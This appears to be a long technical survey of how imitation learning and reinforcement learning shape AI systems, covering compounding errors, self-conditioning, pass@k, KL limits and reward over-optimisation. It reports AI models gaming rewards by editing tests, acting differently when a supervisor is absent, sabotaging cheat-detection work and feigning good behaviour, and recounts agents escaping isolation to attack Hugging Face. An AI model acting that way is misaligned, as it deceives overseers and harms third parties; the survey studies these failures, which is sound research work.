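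This proof applies to every method that learns only from an expert's recordings, including reinforcement learning from recorded data, as long as the resulting policy is smooth and consistent. It shows that errors can grow, but not that they usually do. The simulated walker in Foster's experiments also had continuous actions, but its errors did not grow with the length of the task. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that simple cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

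### Looking further back

Developers of robots that learn by imitation already use action chunking, in which the policy looks at the scene once, predicts its next several actions, and carries them out before looking again. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) explains how this slows the growth of errors.

Suppose the robot has drifted a distance d from where the demonstrator would have been. In the setting they analyse, a difference in the situation can change the policy's action by at most the same amount, and differences in situation and action can both carry over in full to the next situation. The drift can therefore grow as follows:

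1. A policy that sees only the current situation may choose an action that is wrong by d, because of the drift, plus its own error ε.
2. The next situation can then be off by d + (d + ε), or 2d + ε, so the drift can double at every step. Lazzati and colleagues prove that in some environments the extra cost over T steps is of the order of 2ᵀ × ε.
3. A policy that commits to k actions bases all of them on the same observation, so each is wrong by at most about d + ε. After k steps the drift is at most d + k(d + ε), which is roughly k + 1 times what it was. The extra cost is then at most of the order of (k + 1)^(T/k) × ε.

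Over 20 steps, doubling every time multiplies an error by about a million. With chunks of ten actions, the factor is 11², or 121.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the same limit for a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on what the robot saw k steps earlier. The theoretical gain therefore comes from using older observations, which errors have had less time to affect, rather than from making fewer decisions. The gain depends on predicting the demonstrator's actions accurately that far ahead. In recordings of people controlling robots, this was easier than predicting the action from the current image. One reason is that people pause, for instance to check that they have gripped a drawer handle, and a single image doesn't show how long they have waited.

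The table shows how often each kind of policy succeeded on Libero-90, a set of 90 robot tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and on four harder tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic.

| Tasks | Current observation only | Action chunks | Delayed observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Robomimic: Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% |
| Robomimic: Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% |
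| Robomimic: Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% |
| Robomimic: Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

A delay alone matched chunking on Libero-90 but gave only part of the gain on Robomimic. Lazzati and colleagues attribute the rest to an averaging effect. A chunked policy learns to predict each action from several earlier observations, so using it resembles combining several models. When they picked the delay at random at each step, which also uses all those predictions, success on Tool Hang rose to 71.8%.

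All of these policies learned from demonstrations, without practice or reward. But a robot acting on an old observation can't respond to something that has just happened, such as a person reaching into its path.

Chunking is not enough when the system is unstable without constant control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee that errors won't grow exponentially if it uses only ordinary demonstrations, so developers have to collect different data. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that adding random noise to the expert's actions during some of the demonstrations is enough. The expert then has to correct the resulting disturbances, and the learner can imitate the recorded corrections. The proof assumes that the expert can recover from disturbances of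 limited size.

On a simulated running robot, this method did about as well as more advanced methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On a simulated humanoid, Zhang and colleagues found that DAgger could do worse, because its early policies performed so badly that the situations they reached were of little use for training. In some tasks, developers can therefore reduce brittleness without letting the learner act during training. They only need recordings of someone recovering from mistakes, but collecting these by jolting the controls would be dangerous on a public road.

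### Language models and their own mistakes

Language models have discrete actions and shared parameters, so two of Foster's conditions hold. But a model working on a long task also reads a record of everything it has done so far, so errors can build up in another way. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this effect with a simple task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model was given a dictionary that matched common five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

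The models came from the openly available Qwen3 and Gemma3 families and ranged from 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. They had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. A model that was right 99% of the time at every turn would get through 69 turns without an error about half the time. The best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns.

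Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct whenever the model added the right number, even to a wrong total. To find out why, they replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the history had no errors, so length alone did some harm. It fell further as the proportion of errors increased, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

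Larger models performed better over long histories, but not when those histories contained errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but got worse as errors were added.

Self-conditioning may be a result of good imitation. In ordinary text, a page with several wrong sums is more likely than most to contain another, so a model that predicts text accurately should predict more mistakes after some have appeared. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the model is producing the most likely continuation of the text so far. If so, Foster's result doesn't protect against self-conditioning, because it guarantees only that the learner will behave like its demonstrator. More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help either.

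The effect could matter for safety if it extends beyond arithmetic. A coding agent that has taken one shortcut might treat its own record as the work of a programmer who takes shortcuts, much as models fine-tuned on insecure code seem to adopt the character of someone who would write it. Sinha and colleagues did not test this, but they examined records of failed runs on three sets of more realistic agent tasks. They estimated that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, with the agent repeating or building on an earlier mistake, though they acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

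#### Whether reasoning training removes the effect

The Qwen3 models can also run in a thinking mode, learned partly through reinforcement learning, in which they reason at length before answering. In this mode self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for this result, and their experiment doesn't decide between them, so it is weaker evidence for reward than it looks. Reinforcement learning may have made the models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. Alternatively, the way the models used the record may have protected them. Their reasoning from earlier turns was removed from it, and they did not refer back to their previous answers in the reasoning that the researchers inspected.

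A further test supports the second explanation. When Sinha and colleagues deleted older turns from the history of models that were not using the thinking mode, those models also stayed accurate for longer, without any new training. Deleting turns works only for tasks that no longer need them, such as keeping a running total. Telling models to check their earlier answers was less successful, because the checking used up space and introduced new errors.

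Two other studies are relevant to these findings, though neither repeats the experiment. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models of the same family can keep an accurate count over a long task if they only have to add one each time and write down the result. The rate at which errors build up therefore depends heavily on how hard each step is. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) examines small models that repeat a command just after seeing it fail. It cites Yang's finding that a second attempt goes wrong more often when the failed one is still in the model's context, but notes that clearing the record also deletes the information about what went wrong. A coding agent usually needs that information, so deleting history is less practical for it than for a model adding up numbers.

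### Labels, distillation and reward

Where better recordings and tidier histories are not enough, the learner has to practise, and something has to tell it how it did. An expert can label the situations it reaches, as in DAgger. On-policy distillation does the same for language models, with a stronger model as the expert. The student model writes a response or works through a task, the teacher model gives its own probabilities for each next token along the way, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. In a common version, the objective is to

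minimise KL(π ‖ π₀), averaged over the student's own trajectories,

where π is the student and π₀ is the teacher. This is the KL-penalised objective with the reward set to zero and the teacher as the base policy.

The objective contains no reward, so nothing draws the student towards actions its teacher wouldn't take. The student practises recovering from mistakes without optimisation pushing it off-distribution, so most of the safety argument for imitation still applies, provided the teacher behaves well. If the teacher learned through reinforcement learning to edit tests, the student will learn that too.

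Foster and colleagues describe a two-step task in which labels on the learner's own attempts help a great deal. The expert's behaviour is very complicated at the first step but simple at the second. Cloning has to learn the complicated step, which may take an enormous number of demonstrations. A learner with labels can do the first step badly and learn to correct the result at the second, which takes only a few attempts. Foster and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, but in many real tasks it is also easier to fix a clumsy start than to copy how an expert starts.

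They also consider a kind of feedback that falls between labels and reward, in which the expert estimates how much worse each action would be than their own choice if they took over afterwards. This can be far more useful than a label when several actions are equally good, because the learner doesn't have to copy the expert's habits in choosing between them. But it gives the learner scores to optimise, so the learner could exploit mistakes in the expert's estimates.

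Labels are only as good as the expert's understanding of the situations the learner reaches. A teacher model that has only imitated people may do no better than its student in a situation no person has faced. Sinha's results also suggest that a teacher that reads a record full of the student's errors may become more likely to continue them. Developers could choose a teacher without this weakness or show the teacher a corrected history, but they can't assume that a larger model will give sound labels.

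#### What reward adds

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, a 2025 paper on fine-tuning language models from human preferences, finds that reward doesn't help when judging an answer is as hard as producing one. This is evidence against the idea that reward is valuable mainly because it gives the learner practice. The paper also shows, as Xiao and colleagues do, that optimising against a reward model and fitting the policy directly to people's preferences are equivalent under ideal conditions. Both methods use the same human data, and having the model generate more text adds no information about what people want.

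In practice, training with a reward model did better. The experiments trained Pythia, a family of small open models, to write summaries. All the training runs used the same loss function, direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better summary in a pair relative to the worse one. Offline training used the original pairs of summaries. For online training, the model wrote 25 new summaries for each prompt, and a reward model trained on the same human preferences picked the best and worst. GPT-4o then compared the models' summaries with ones written by people.

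| Training of the 1.4-billion-parameter model | Preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% |
| Offline | 49.7% |
| Offline, two passes through the data | 52.2% |
| Online, starting from supervised fine-tuning | 56.1% |
| Online, starting from the offline model | 59.3% |

The paper's explanation is that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. A reward model can learn to recognise good summaries from limited data, and reinforcement learning then looks only for policies that do well by that simple standard. To test this, the researchers removed the difference in difficulty. Two-word summaries are hardly harder to write than to judge, and online training raised their success rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. When summaries were instead scored by how many words they shared with a hidden reference, judging them required knowing the answer, and online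 training brought no improvement.

In both of these tests the model still learned from its own output, so practice alone can't explain the earlier gains. But the experiments used short texts, without expert labels or distillation. The paper notes that the usual reason for practice, learning to recover from mistakes, doesn't obviously apply to a model that can add words but not delete them. That reason does apply to a coding agent, which can undo a bad edit.

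Brittleness is therefore a weak argument for reward wherever someone can supply good labels or demonstrate recoveries. The better argument is that people can often recognise a good result they couldn't have produced, and reward lets a system learn from that judgement. The system could then do better than the demonstrator, which would be a reason to use reward even if imitators recovered from every mistake.

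## How far reinforcement learning moves systems from human behaviour

A language model that learns from reward can do better than the people it first imitated, but only by acting differently from them. Much of the safety case for imitation still applies after reinforcement learning if this difference is small, but if it is large, the case covers only models trained only by imitation, which developers no longer build. Researchers have compared abilities, probabilities, written reasoning and conduct, and the size of the difference depends on which of these they measure.

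### Whether training adds new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gives a model abilities that its base model lacked. Average scores can't settle this, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts gets almost no credit for it. Yue and colleagues therefore let each model attempt each problem many times, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. Researchers call this measure pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If a model is right c times in n attempts, the chance that k of those attempts, picked at random, include a right one is

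pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems on 5% of attempts. Its pass@1 is 5% and its pass@100 is over 99%. Training then raises its success on one problem to 90% and lowers it on the other to zero. Pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@100 falls to 50% because the model now never solves the second problem.

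Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The mathematics models had between 7 billion and 32 billion parameters and had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

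Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems. The table shows the share of problems it solved as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
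| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, the success rate on a single attempt at a new problem nearly tripled, but the share of new problems solved within 256 attempts fell by five percentage points. The fall is less certain than the rise, because with three of the six training algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, the trained model solved at least as many new problems within 256 attempts as the base model did. Their results are stronger evidence that training added few abilities than that it removed many.

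A base model given hundreds of attempts might sometimes reach the right number by luck. To check, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind right answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics questions. The base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained valid reasoning. The trained model also solved 25, with valid reasoning for 23. The programming results followed the same pattern, and programs are harder to get right by guessing because they have to pass every test.

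The two kinds of model also solved mostly the same problems. Of the 30 problems in a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In one batch of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved all but one of those. Yue and colleagues make the stronger claim that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model. They support this by showing that the base model gave high probability to the trained model's answers, but they checked only two problems.

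Reinforcement learning also makes a model's answers less varied, which might explain why extra attempts help it less. When Yue and colleagues made the trained model's answers as random as the base model's, the trained model did slightly better but still fell behind the base model. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower.

A model fine-tuned on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger system, solved more problems than its base model no matter how many attempts the two models were given. In this comparison, imitation added abilities and reinforcement learning did not, though the model imitated another AI system, not people.

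These results imply that a policy can score much higher than the base model while having only a small KL divergence from it. If a base model solves a problem once in 256 attempts, a policy that always solves it can have a divergence as low as ln 256, or about 5.5 nats. That is less than the 6.9 nats needed to make a model always edit the tests when the base model does so once in a thousand attempts.

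#### Long tasks

The models Yue and colleagues tested are small by current standards, and each wrote one answer for a program to check. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, or training agents that act over many turns, might produce new abilities. Later in 2025, *ProRL*, a paper by researchers at Nvidia, claimed that models given prolonged reinforcement learning had solved problems that base models failed to solve however many attempts they had.

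Steven Byrnes doubts that such results show a new kind of reasoning. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem once in 10²⁰ attempts, or effectively never. If training raises the success rate for each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem on 36% of attempts, using only steps that it sometimes took before.

Byrnes is right that this would be a modest change in how the model reasons, but what the model can do as a result matters more for safety. A coding agent that could already carry out each step of a break-in, but had never managed them all in a row, poses a different kind of risk once it can.

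### Why learning from its own attempts keeps a model close

Yue and colleagues counted solved problems, whereas Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measured how far the model's probabilities moved. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning that gave a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, then tested them on unrelated skills.

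Models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier skills, while fine-tuned models that did equally well on the new task lost much more, especially after training on mathematics. A model's KL divergence from the starting model, measured only on the new task, predicted how much it had forgotten. This divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96% in a small experiment in which a network learned to tell odd digits from even ones.

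Shenfeld and colleagues put the starting model first in the KL divergence, which suits a study of forgetting. This order is less useful for detecting when a rare action has become common, the change that matters most for reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning in two ways that might have kept the models close to their starting points. It trains the model on its own attempts, and it pushes the model away from wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested these differences separately on the chemistry task. A model that learned only from its own correct answers stayed about as close to its starting point as one that had full reinforcement learning. A model that learned from right and wrong answers written by other systems drifted about as far as a fine-tuned one. Training on the model's own attempts was therefore what kept it close to its starting point.

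When the reward is 1 or 0, each round of training shifts the model towards its own successes, weighted by how often it produced each one. The model was already fairly likely to produce each of these successes.

The always-successful policy closest to the starting model removes that model's failures and keeps its successes in their original proportions. Its KL divergence from the starting model, now with the new policy first, is −ln p, where p is the starting model's chance of success. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, the policy gradient leads to the closest always-successful policy that the model can represent. Neural networks don't meet all of these conditions, so real training may reach a different policy.

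Yue's results suggest that a trained model can stay close to its base model on average and still lose some of its abilities. The trained models could no longer solve some problems that the base model had solved by chance, whereas ideal training would have taught them to solve all of those problems.

#### When the closest solution is a hack

The successful policy closest to human behaviour can still be unsafe. If the coding agent can try several fixes before submitting one, keeping only the successes produces an agent that edits the tests on just 0.24% of tasks, at a divergence of 0.87 nats. On the much harder bugs, people find a passing fix on one task in a thousand and edit the tests on another one in a thousand, so the same procedure produces an agent that edits the tests half the time. Its divergence is 6.2 nats, the smallest possible for a policy that always passes.

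The preference for nearby solutions therefore protects against a hack only if the starting model succeeds honestly much more often than it cheats, and if an honest fix earns as much reward as editing the tests.

#### Close to what

Fine-tuning moved the models further than reinforcement learning did, partly because of the examples Shenfeld and colleagues chose. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the worked solutions for mathematics and GPT-4o wrote those for chemistry, so the smaller model was trained to imitate other systems. In the experiment with digits, fine-tuning on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the starting model's own answers preserved more of its earlier abilities than reinforcement learning did. How far a model moves seems to depend on how much the training examples differ from what it already does, and the model's own attempts, which reinforcement learning uses, differ least.

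A model can also stay close to its starting model and still be far from human behaviour. The language model in these experiments had already been through its developers' post-training, and companies put their leading models through many rounds. Each round could change a model only slightly while its total distance from human behaviour kept growing. Shenfeld and colleagues say nobody knows whether their results hold for the largest models.

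Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how each model represented paragraphs from Wikipedia before and after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, similarity was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after fine-tuning. Other researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's parameters. Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to the number format that developers commonly use, which rounds away very small changes. When they repeated the training with a more precise format, the changes were no longer limited to a small share of parameters.

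### How much of a model's ability comes from imitation

Byrnes argued in 2026 that language models still owe most of their ability to imitation. He accepts that reinforcement learning is very useful and that companies will do more of it. His claim is about where the bulk of a model's skills and concepts come from, and he gives several reasons for it:

- In pretraining, a model gets a correction for every token. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it may write thousands of tokens before it learns whether the answer was right. Byrnes estimates that if half of the computing power for training went to reinforcement learning, this might supply only 0.01% of the information the model takes in.
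- The reward usually depends on the final answer, so it gives the model no reason to keep its reasoning readable. If reinforcement learning had built the model's skills, the reasoning should look like random symbols. It is sometimes odd, but people can mostly follow it.
- AI companies still spend money on examples for their models to imitate.
- Studies such as Yue's suggest that base models can already do much of what trained models do.

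He illustrates the balance with invented numbers. Suppose a program that picks tokens at random has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of completing some task. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, and reinforcement learning then raises it to 90%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, imitation contributes about 322 bits and reinforcement learning about 10.

Byrnes contrasts this with AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games to copy. Within days it had gone beyond what people had worked out over centuries. Language models have recently produced new mathematical results, but Byrnes notes that mathematicians can usually follow these with concepts they already have. He would expect much stranger results from a system that had built its own mathematics through reinforcement learning.

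#### Why a small change can still matter

The usual reply is that the amount of information is a poor guide to its importance. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up space in a model but has no effect on how dangerous the model is, while its goals and general habits of reasoning could take up very little space and matter enormously. One reader made this point to Byrnes by noting that a complete reinforcement learning program fits in about 500 lines of code.

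Byrnes's own example supports the reply. Ten bits are enough to raise the share of tasks in which an agent takes some action from 0.1% to 90%. That is a welcome improvement when the action is finishing a proof, but it could also make an agent that almost never cheats by editing the tests do so nearly every time.

Byrnes largely agrees, though he adds that imitation shapes goals as well as knowledge. A pretrained model will continue "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat, and once developers connect it to tools, it can act on such plans. He expects systems that get their abilities from reward to be ruthless by default, and he thinks current models already behave that way at times. He concludes that if a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning caused this, the much larger amounts that companies plan could make it considerably worse.

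His claim about ability is therefore more secure than any conclusion about safety drawn from it. Most of a model's knowledge can come from people even if reward determines how the model uses it.

### Reasoning that people find hard to follow

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in January 2025, is the best-known example of a model moving away from how people write. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a pretrained model without supervised fine-tuning first. It rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place. The model's single-attempt success rate on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 16% to more than 70%.

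The reasoning became long and hard to read, and it mixed languages, often English and Chinese. Nothing in the reward discouraged this. For the successor, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, many drafted by AI models and revised by people. It also added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered the model's scores.

That small loss suggests that the most successful reasoning had begun to differ slightly from the most readable reasoning. Bilingual people also mix languages. R1-Zero had moved away from how most people write out a solution, but it still used human words and recognisable mathematics.

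Yue and colleagues note that DeepSeek's approach inspired many open projects, and they tested mathematics models from such projects. They also found that base models sometimes wrote long solutions in which they corrected their own mistakes, a behaviour many people had credited to reinforcement learning. The same kind of training can therefore appear to change a model's scores and style a lot but its abilities only a little. However, the models they tested were much smaller than R1-Zero, so the results may not apply to it.

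### Changes in conduct

Measures of ability and readability don't show whether a model has become less honest. Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid examined this in November 2025, using programming tasks from the company's production training that they knew a model could cheat on. They taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat, through documents or in its instructions, and then trained it on these tasks by reinforcement learning.

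At about the same point in training that the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with people who had harmful aims, and when the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses included reasoning about how to appear better behaved than it was. When they asked it to work on software for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversations, but some misconduct remained when it acted as an agent.

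This is a large change in conduct, and it came from realistic training tasks. But the researchers had taught the model how to cheat, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would discover these hacks on its own. Training without reward can also spread one fault to many. Betley and colleagues got a similar effect by fine-tuning models on insecure code. Context mattered in both cases. When Anthropic told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, the model kept cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

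#### Hacks that are close at hand

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, used simpler tasks, adapted from a set of small grid games that DeepMind researchers published in 2017. In each game, a language model reads a map made of text characters and chooses a direction to move. It earns an observed reward, which is the proxy, while a hidden reward measures whether it did what the designers intended.

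In Boat Race, the agent gets points for crossing arrows that mark the way round a track, and the designers want it to complete laps. It can also earn points by stepping back and forth over one arrow. In Absent Supervisor, the observed reward deducts points for taking a shortcut only when a supervisor is present, but the hidden reward always deducts them. Çağatan and Zhao trained models with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. The table gives approximate results for the two largest.

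| Game and model size | Observed reward before | Hidden reward before | Observed reward after | Hidden reward after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7 billion | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14 billion | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7 billion | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14 billion | −62.5 | −62.5 | 40 | 25 |

(The figures for the 7-billion-parameter model in Absent Supervisor come from two of three runs, as the third made little progress. The 14-billion-parameter runs ended before training had fully settled.)

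Çağatan and Zhao conclude that reinforcement learning does not correct reward hacking and widens the gap between the two rewards. The table supports this, but the hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted, also rose in every row. The untrained models played so badly that even learning to cheat raised it. However, the models did not go on to learn the intended behaviour. In Boat Race, an agent that completed laps could earn a hidden reward of about 50.

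Çağatan and Zhao tried comparing individual moves instead of whole games, encouraging the agent to explore, letting it see ten past moves instead of two, and rewarding it for varying its output, but none of these prevented the hacks. They attribute this to the models' initial competence, which lets a model read the map and find the nearest source of points at once. Training then reinforces that behaviour before the model has tried the intended route.

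This suggests that reward hacking doesn't require moving far from the starting model. In Boat Race, the hack was close to what the models already tended to do, and completing laps was further from it. GPT-5-mini, with no training on the game, also stepped back and forth, and continued even after noting the repetition in its reasoning. The tendency isn't universal, since a larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training on the game.

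The word "hacking" seems a little harsh, because the models' instructions listed the possible moves but did not explain the purpose of the game. In Boat Race, a person who knew only that arrows gave points might also have stepped back and forth over one. When Çağatan and Zhao told another large model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden reward in that game rose from −9 to 22 without any training.

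### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably its own agents, which it had been testing for hacking ability, and published a technical report in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a brief investigation the same month. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

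METR judged that the agents' main motive was to understand how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. On that reading, the harm to Hugging Face was a means to that end. This fits what critics of reinforcement learning expect from systems that have spent much of their training being scored. The agents' behaviour was also far more serious than gaining a few extra points in a grid game, because they acted against a real company that had no part in the test.

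The role of reinforcement learning is harder to establish. OpenAI had asked the agents to do well at hacking, and human hackers in the same position might also look for the scoring system. The agents could also have been imitating one another. A model that reads hundreds of messages about an attack may continue in the same way, much as Sinha's models made more mistakes after reading a record full of mistakes. To separate these causes, researchers would need to run the same test on copies of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, a comparison that one incident can't provide.

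The incident shows that comparing one system with one person leaves out the effect of numbers. People sometimes break rules to find out how an examiner will mark them, so the aim is not alien. But no examiner has faced 700 nearly identical candidates who share what they find and act together. A tendency that would be tolerable in one agent can become dangerous when a company runs a thousand copies.

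### Near by one measure and far by another

The studies can all be right, because they measure different things. The table applies their measures to three hypothetical changes to the coding agent. In the first, the agent edits the tests on every task. In the second, it types the same commands as before but writes its reasoning in a mixture of languages, so that each of 1,000 words diverges from the base policy by one nat. In the third, its success rate on each step of a 20-step repair rises from 10% to 95%.

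| Change | KL divergence for the task | Abilities | Readability | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always edits the tests | 6.9 nats | No change | No change | Much worse |
| Reasons in mixed languages | 1,000 nats | No change | Much worse | No change |
| Becomes reliable at a long repair | About 40 nats | Success rises from almost 0% to 36% | No change | No change |

The agent that always cheats is the closest to the base policy, and the only one whose conduct has become worse. Pass@k wouldn't reveal the change, because the base policy also edits the tests if it has enough attempts. The cheating agent's reasoning might be perfectly clear. The agent that mixes languages is more than a hundred times further from the base policy by KL divergence, yet it does the same work as before. Its new style still reduces safety, because people would find it harder to notice a later change in its conduct.

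KL divergence weights departures from the base policy only by their probabilities, so an unusual word counts as much as an equally unusual crime. Averaging makes rare misconduct even harder to see. If the agent edits the tests on one kind of task that makes up 1% of its work, and otherwise behaves as before, its average divergence is about 0.07 nats per task. An agent that only stopped asking for help, and took its other actions in the same proportions as people do, would diverge by 0.36 nats, about five times as much.

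## Whether a limit on divergence prevents reward hacking

A policy's conduct can change seriously even when its KL divergence from the base policy is small. Developers who limit divergence nevertheless hope that a policy close to a trusted base policy can't do much harm, even if its proxy reward is wrong. If the base policy deserves this trust, whether the limit works depends on how the proxy reward is wrong and which measure of distance the limit uses.

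### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes as a policy moves away from its starting point. Paying people to judge every version of a model would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" score as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses with this model and trained weaker proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of them. They then optimised language models against the proxies, either by reinforcement learning or by drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score (best-of-n).

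With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fit the results:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the proxy. Under the first formula, the gold score returns to its starting value at twice the d of its peak, or four times the KL divergence. Under the second, it does so at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 responses (about 6 nats), and it still fit the data when they extended the test to 60,000 responses (about 10 nats).

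Larger proxy reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar change in reward, so a safe KL limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for another.

Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning raised the proxy score at any given divergence, but not the gold score. The penalty made the policy stop diverging sooner, much as ending training early would have. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. If it holds generally, developers can use a KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation only if they know roughly where the gold score peaks, and they cannot tell that from the proxy score.

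#### Results with newer models

Later experiments have mostly confirmed this pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preference pairs. Over-optimisation can therefore occur even without a separate reward model.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao's set-up with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the safe budget depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the greatest possible gain in true reward grows with

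√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget. Once K exceeds roughly ln M, further divergence brings no more true reward and risks losing some. Multiplying the data by 500 therefore justifies only about 6 more nats (ln 500).

When Aouad and colleagues increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gold score grew about as predicted, but for the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fit almost equally well. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a new one, so their results may not fully apply to reinforcement learning.

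*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested KL penalties with weights from 0.001 to 0.1 by training Llama-3.1-8B against a judge built from Qwen3-14B. A stronger model assessed the results. The policies exploited the weaker judge to a similar extent at every weight. A strong enough penalty would stop this by holding the policy at its starting point, but that would also prevent any improvement.

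*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as recent models whose developers left out the divergence penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, because it slows training and may not improve the result.

### Rare, enormous errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) explains when a KL limit fails completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper treats the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. The outcome depends largely on how quickly larger errors become rarer under the base policy. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

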